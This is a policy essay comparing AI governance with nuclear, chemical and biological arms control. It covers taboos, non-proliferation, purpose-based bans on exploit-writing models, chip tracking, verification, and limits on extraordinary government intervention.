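In the 1950s many American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) quotes Admiral Arthur Radford, then the country's top military officer, who predicted in 1956 that the world would come to accept their use. Instead a taboo developed, which Tannenwald defines as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. She means the belief that such use is wrong, not just the fact that nobody has done it since 1945.

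The nuclear taboo has what Tannenwald calls a "bright line". It covers every nuclear weapon, even one that would do less damage than a conventional bombing raid. Military planners had traditionally argued that a weapon's morality depends only on how it is used. The opposing view, that nuclear weapons are unacceptable however they are used, gradually won. Tannenwald gives much of the credit to protest movements, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons, which campaigned for decades against the wishes of the American government.

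The usual alternative explanation is that states feared retaliation. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, point to cases in which states had little to fear. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or other early crises, when it had a near monopoly on them. In the Second World War it did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in the tunnels of Pacific islands, although gas would have been very effective and Japan posed no threat of retaliating in kind. Price and Tannenwald also ask why governments should have dreaded gas more than firebombing, which could kill more people. They conclude that the chemical taboo is a political construction and that the properties of gas alone cannot explain it.

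These cases show that fear of retaliation does not fully explain the restraint, but they cannot show how much the taboo contributed. Price and Tannenwald themselves list other reasons, including a shortage of bombs, doubts about their military value, and luck.

If they are right, an AI capability would not have to be as destructive as a nuclear bomb to become taboo. But the taboo would still need a line that people recognise. Criminals and intelligence agencies break into computers every day, so a taboo on AI-assisted hacking would have to stigmatise something already routine. Investigators can also rarely tell from the damage whether the attacker used a model. A taboo on attacking hospitals by any means would be easier to establish. A strong taboo against biological weapons already exists, and someone who used a chatbot to make one would be breaking it.

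### Four norms that can come apart

People who want to govern AI like nuclear weapons usually have several norms in mind. Under a non-use norm, states may have a weapon but should not use it. Under a non-transfer norm, those who have it should not pass it on. Verification lets outsiders check whether everyone is keeping their promises. Special legal status means that governments create separate laws and agencies for the technology, as they did for atomic energy.

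States often adopt some of these norms without the others. The nuclear taboo is mainly a norm against use, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their weapons until complete disarmament. A treaty in force since 2021 bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids possession, but *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that no global agency inspects laboratories to enforce it.

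The nuclear norm against transfer has worked better than many people expected. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara thought in the 1960s that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany were on his list, and none of them has built one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason, because some of these countries also had American protection.

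A non-transfer norm depends on suppliers who gain from withholding what they have. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews research on why this condition took so long to develop. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead and rejected it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible two decades later, when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

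AI suppliers have not reached that point. Z.ai and Moonshot publish their models' weights partly because this wins them users, and they have little reason to help preserve an American lead. China's government might view these releases differently if criminals began using the models heavily against Chinese companies.

### Controlling a material or banning a purpose

The nuclear system mostly controls materials. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) explains that the IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects power plants and research reactors in countries without nuclear weapons. Its inspectors check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to military use.

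This works because, as Klyman and Piliero explain, a country can run an ordinary nuclear power plant without making bomb material, whether by enriching uranium to bomb grade or by extracting plutonium from used fuel. The United States has nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, and it tries to get its partners to accept fuel from abroad and give up enrichment. An inspector can then look for a forbidden material or process without knowing what anyone intends.

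Many toxic chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention bans them by purpose, under a rule called the general purpose criterion. Under the treaty text published by the OPCW, the body that oversees the convention, toxic chemicals and their ingredients are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also fit the permitted purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, the Indian office that implements the treaty, describes this as an objective test alongside the test of intent.

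The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out that prohibition is the default. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose, so the rule also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

The convention also lists chemicals for closer control in three schedules. According to the World Trade Organization, Schedule 1 contains chemicals that have been used as weapons or pose a high risk, and that have little or no peaceful use. States face strict limits on transferring these chemicals. Factories that make scheduled chemicals are subject to the treaty's industry checks, according to *Information About the Convention* from the National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. The schedules therefore help inspectors decide where to look, while the purpose rule still defines what is forbidden.

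### Chlorine under the convention

Chlorine disinfects drinking water and goes into many industrial products. It can also kill people who breathe it, and armies used it in the First World War. It is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules.

Suppose a town's waterworks uses 20 tonnes of chlorine a year and keeps 3 tonnes in stock. Chlorine is toxic, so the Chemical Weapons Convention applies. The stock is not a chemical weapon, because disinfecting water is a permitted purpose and a little under two months' supply is a sensible amount to keep for it.

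Now suppose an armed group steals one tonne of chlorine. It doesn't need the chlorine to treat water and is attaching explosives to the cylinders. The chlorine is the same, but its purpose is now prohibited, so it is a chemical weapon even before the group hurts anyone. The altered cylinders may count as weapons too, because the group has designed them to release the gas.

The case is harder if the waterworks suddenly orders 60 tonnes, enough for three years. The manager may fear a shortage, or an employee may be planning to sell some of it. The quantity gives the authorities a reason to ask about the order, though it does not prove a crime.

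Chlorine is not a scheduled chemical, so it is exempt from the routine checks that scheduled chemicals undergo. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains that governments must still take "necessary measures" to keep such chemicals from becoming weapons, for example by making stocks harder to divert. Attackers have still used chlorine in recent years. A purpose rule can make such an attack clearly illegal but be unable to stop it. A ban on chlorine itself might have stopped more attacks, but many people would have lost their clean water.

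### What would a purpose rule mean for a bug-finding tool?

A similar rule for software might prohibit tools and exploits for breaking into computers, except when someone has them for authorised testing, repair or research. The number and kind of exploits would have to fit that purpose.

Under this rule, an AI model that can write exploits would stay on sale, as chlorine does. A security firm hired by a hospital could use the model to write exploits for the hospital's software, provided it reported what it found. A man who had ransomware and working exploits for 40 companies that had never hired him would be breaking the rule, even if he had not yet attacked anyone.

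American law on bomb-making instructions moved in this direction. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, the first draft of a 1995 bill would have made it a crime to distribute such instructions online. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. OpenAI's rules for Daybreak and the 2017 exemptions for sharing knowledge about software flaws also depend partly on purpose.

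The test of quantity works much less well for software. An attacker can use one small exploit file against thousands of computers, whereas chlorine takes up space and runs out. A better test would be whether the owner of the target systems has agreed. A developer that hosts a model could ask users to prove they control a server by putting a code on it, as some online services already do with websites. This check would have been an obstacle for the hacker in Addis Ababa, who told the models he had permission. It would not help with research on software such as OpenBSD, which anyone may study on their own machine, and nobody could apply it to someone running GLM-5.3 at home.

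Governments also disagree about which purposes to prohibit. Countries that join the Chemical Weapons Convention give up their own chemical weapons, but many governments want to keep hacking for espionage and war. They have sometimes agreed to narrower limits. Klyman and Piliero cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations. An international rule against hacking for certain purposes would probably have to start with a similarly narrow ban, perhaps on attacks that shut down hospitals.

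Biology is an easier case because treaties already forbid making biological or chemical weapons. A rule that judges AI help with pathogens by its purpose could rely on that agreement and would need only better ways to detect violations.

### The case for treating AI as a weapon

*Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026), published nine days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, calls the model the company's "nuclear moment". Krishnan, an intelligence officer in the US Navy Reserve, makes the comparison because both can be used to coerce, and does not claim that an exploit could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb. A nuclear state can force concessions that it once could have won only by defeating an enemy. Krishnan thinks models like Mythos could give almost anyone a power to coerce that only strong governments used to have.

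He adds that American cyber strategy assumes the most dangerous hackers work for states, which the United States can restrain by breaking into their networks in return. This does little to deter an unknown amateur. Dangerous tools have also leaked before, as in 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools from the National Security Agency. Other attackers used them in WannaCry and NotPetya. Those attacks shut down hospitals and crippled shipping companies, and Krishnan puts the damage at $10 billion.

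The comparison with nuclear coercion is weaker than his warning about crime. A nuclear threat is still frightening after a government announces it, but a hacker who reveals which flaw he plans to use gives his target a chance to fix it. Criminals get around this by locking a victim's files first and then demanding money. This can devastate a hospital, but it resembles gang extortion more than a confrontation between nuclear powers.

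Krishnan's remedies also have little to do with arms control. He wants one senior official with authority over several departments, and faster sharing of newly found flaws. He draws on safety regulation for civilian industries, namely aviation regulators, who can ground a whole fleet at once, and the American rules that require nuclear power plants to maintain monitored cyber defences. Officials have also used dramatic language, such as Emil Michael's description of Mythos as "a separate national security moment", but such language does not make clear which kind of control the speaker wants.

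A much more detailed plan comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They do not expect to keep advanced AI from China or other great powers, and they think security tight enough to do so would drive away many of the researchers American companies need. Their nonproliferation plan is aimed at terrorists and small hostile states. It has three parts:

- **Compute security** means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them.
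- **Information security** means protecting model weights and research from theft and leaks.
- **AI security** means building safeguards that detect and block misuse, much as DNA suppliers screen their orders.

Under one proposal, governments would treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with a strong record of compliance might be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres, use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there, and verify the disposal of old ones.

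Chips could also help report their location. A signal travels at most about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip answers a server at a known location within four milliseconds, round trip, it cannot be more than 600 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers could show which country the chip is in, and a chip in the wrong country could switch itself off.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China and the United States, though rivals, could agree to track chips out of self-interest, because neither wants terrorists to get them. The United States helped secure Russia's nuclear and chemical weapons for the same reason after the Soviet Union collapsed. This shared interest is a more realistic basis for cooperation than asking China to accept an American lead, though China would probably still suspect that tracking was meant to slow it down.

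### Why critics reject the nuclear comparison

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes three objections. The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and a country can do without it. In the long run, few industries could do without computing and AI, so strict controls on them would deprive many more people of something useful than nuclear controls do.

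The article also argues that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold enriched uranium and plutonium. An agreement among suppliers works only if outsiders cannot get the material elsewhere, but people can copy technical knowledge and trained models indefinitely.

Finally, a slightly better AI model usually gives a country only a slight advantage, whereas one old nuclear bomb can transform a country's position in the world, so there is a clear difference between having one and having none. According to the article, a future superintelligence might be different, but this is unproven.

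The objection that AI's effects are graduated is strong when applied to how much power a state gains, but weaker for a particular skill, because an attacker either gets into a network or does not. GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's Zero Energy test, but GPT-6 Astra passed it, so progress that looks gradual on a general index can still produce a sharp change on one task. Regulators could set a threshold at such a change, though they would have to keep checking that it still marked a real danger.

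AI's generality is a serious problem for a system that controls materials. Klyman and Piliero observe that AI has no separate peaceful and harmful modes, whereas enrichment levels help distinguish reactors from bombs. Generality is a much weaker objection to a rule based on purpose, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has covered chlorine, which is general-purpose too, for decades. The AI industry is also far more private than the nuclear industry. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models, compared with two built by governments.

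Klyman and Piliero want governments to limit states' conduct even where they cannot limit their capabilities. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for operating their ships near each other without giving up any ships. The AI Frontiers article offers the bodies that set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications as models. Both proposals would be easier to negotiate than an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they would do little to stop criminals who ignore standards, so countries would still need policing and better defences.

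Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and thinks many critics of these works miss their point, because scholars can learn from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI as long as they explain why it would fail. Nuclear history also shows that governments will sometimes discuss radical ideas after a shock, as they did with the Baruch Plan. These are fair reasons to study the comparison, but they don't support a proposal that depends on AI having an essential input that can be controlled as uranium can.

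### Are chips the uranium of AI?

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that advanced chips are the input that critics say AI lacks. A few companies dominate the supply. Nvidia leads in design, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the best chips, relying on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Klyman and Piliero accept that this concentration is one real similarity with nuclear technology, and that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power.

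The plan also relies on evidence that computing power largely determines what a model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that larger training runs have produced better models, but it does not show that a given ability always requires the same number of chips. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a skill by two-thirds each year, a training run that needed 27,000 chips would need only 1,000 after three years, and an effective control would have to cover many more buyers.

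The comparison between chips and nuclear material fails most clearly after training ends. Every bomb contains its own nuclear material, so ten bombs need about ten times as much as one. A developer needs a huge number of chips mainly to train the model. Other people can then copy the weights for almost nothing and run them on far fewer chips, in some cases on a single personal machine. In this respect, a chip is more like part of an enrichment plant than like uranium.

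AI Frontiers adds that smugglers have moved large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, and that Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up. Closer tracking could reduce the smuggling, but confirming that a chip is in Singapore does not show who is renting it or why. The American rule of November 2026 is meant to close part of this gap by requiring suppliers to consider who will use a data centre.

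Chip controls can therefore delay rivals in training the next frontier model, and even AI Frontiers accepts that export controls buy time. But they are a poor way to govern a dangerous capability that is already widely deployed. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they warn that publishing the weights of a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction could be worse than a rival superpower stealing those weights. Once a developer has published them, information security can no longer contain them, and chip tracking can do little to compensate.

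### What could an inspector measure?

Arms control has often depended on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Because the missiles carried different warheads, inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, without opening them or trusting the other side's description.

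Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are studying what happens inside a model, but they do not yet have a method that experts on both sides of a treaty would accept as proof. AISI can measure how well a model attacks a test network, but a dual-use capability is the same whether a defender or an attacker has it.

Inspectors could still count chips, check that a data centre had not hidden a large training run, or test whether a hosted model's filters worked. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a rival's code and report only whether it broke an agreement, so no human inspector would see the rival's secrets. They call this speculative, and both countries would first have to trust the inspecting system. None of these checks would cover copies of an open model on private computers.

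### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Some opponents of weapon-like rules object less to the comparison with weapons than to what governments would do with it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call a government action extraordinary to the extent that it has three features:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that officials expect, not harm that has happened.
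- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose customers might misuse its product.
- It bypasses normal government processes, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An action need not have all three, and having them does not make it wrong, but the more it has, the stronger the reasons for it should be. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest intervention, and voluntary testing before release as fairly low on the scale. They put licences for each new model and bans on open weights much higher.

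Derek Thompson takes the opposing view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He praises Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI resembles earlier inventions such as electricity and the car, which also created monopolies, destroyed some jobs and caused accidents before regulation caught up. But he asks what follows if AI learns to improve itself, which cars never did. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he concludes that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee. He thinks this could justify "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

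Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of general progress, which supports part of Thompson's argument. If a government waits for harm before it acts, a dangerous skill may already have reached millions of users. But such surprises are a better argument for frequent testing and fast emergency powers than for a standing power to ban products, because officials cannot predict the next dangerous skill any better than developers can.

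Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably ask supporters of extraordinary measures where they would stop, and whether they would license every model, ban open weights, or limit where researchers may travel. They also note that the nuclear system did not need rebuilding every few years, but new digital technologies will keep raising similar questions, so special powers meant for one danger could become permanent. They do not rule out precaution, but they want stronger reasons for it. Such reasons are easier to find in biology, where the first clear evidence of harm might be an epidemic.

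The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has all three features. Nobody had publicly shown that an attacker had caused harm with the reported jailbreak, every customer lost access, and the government acted through a private letter. By this test, officials needed very strong evidence, but they published none.

The European Union's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child abuse material scores much lower, although it is an outright ban. People were already making such images and hurting the victims. Legislators passed the ban through the normal process, and anyone could read it months before it took effect. The ban partly has the second feature, because it also restricts companies whose tools other people misuse.

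By the same test, rules for weapons need not be extraordinary in every respect. The Chemical Weapons Convention is precautionary, since it forbids countries to hold chemical weapons even if they never use them, and it places duties on chemical companies that have done nothing wrong. But governments negotiated it openly, and nearly every country has joined. An AI rule could be just as strict and still go through a legislature.

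### What each norm would need

The answers differ between the two main capabilities, because a biological attack needs physical materials and a cyberattack does not.

| Norm | What it needs in order to work | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Help with making pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-use | A clear line, and enough revulsion to deter people from crossing it | Mostly missing, because hacking is routine. A ban on attacking hospitals would have a clearer line. | Largely present, because a taboo on biological weapons already exists |
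| Non-transfer | Something scarce, held by a few suppliers who gain from withholding it | Present only while the ability is confined to closed models | Missing for published weights, but partly present for the materials and equipment |
| Verification | A measurement that separates permitted activity from forbidden activity | Mostly missing. Inspectors can count chips and test models, but neither shows what a user intends. | Partly present, since authorities can check laboratories and DNA orders, but no global agency does so |
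| Special legal status | A stable definition of what the special rules cover | Weak, because the leading models change within months and also do ordinary work | Better, because lawmakers could define a narrow set of dangerous tasks |
| Ban on purposes | Agreement on what is forbidden, and evidence of what someone intends | Agreement on crime but not on espionage or war. Hosts can collect some evidence, but nobody monitors private copies of open models. | Agreement exists, and an attacker's materials and equipment can provide evidence |
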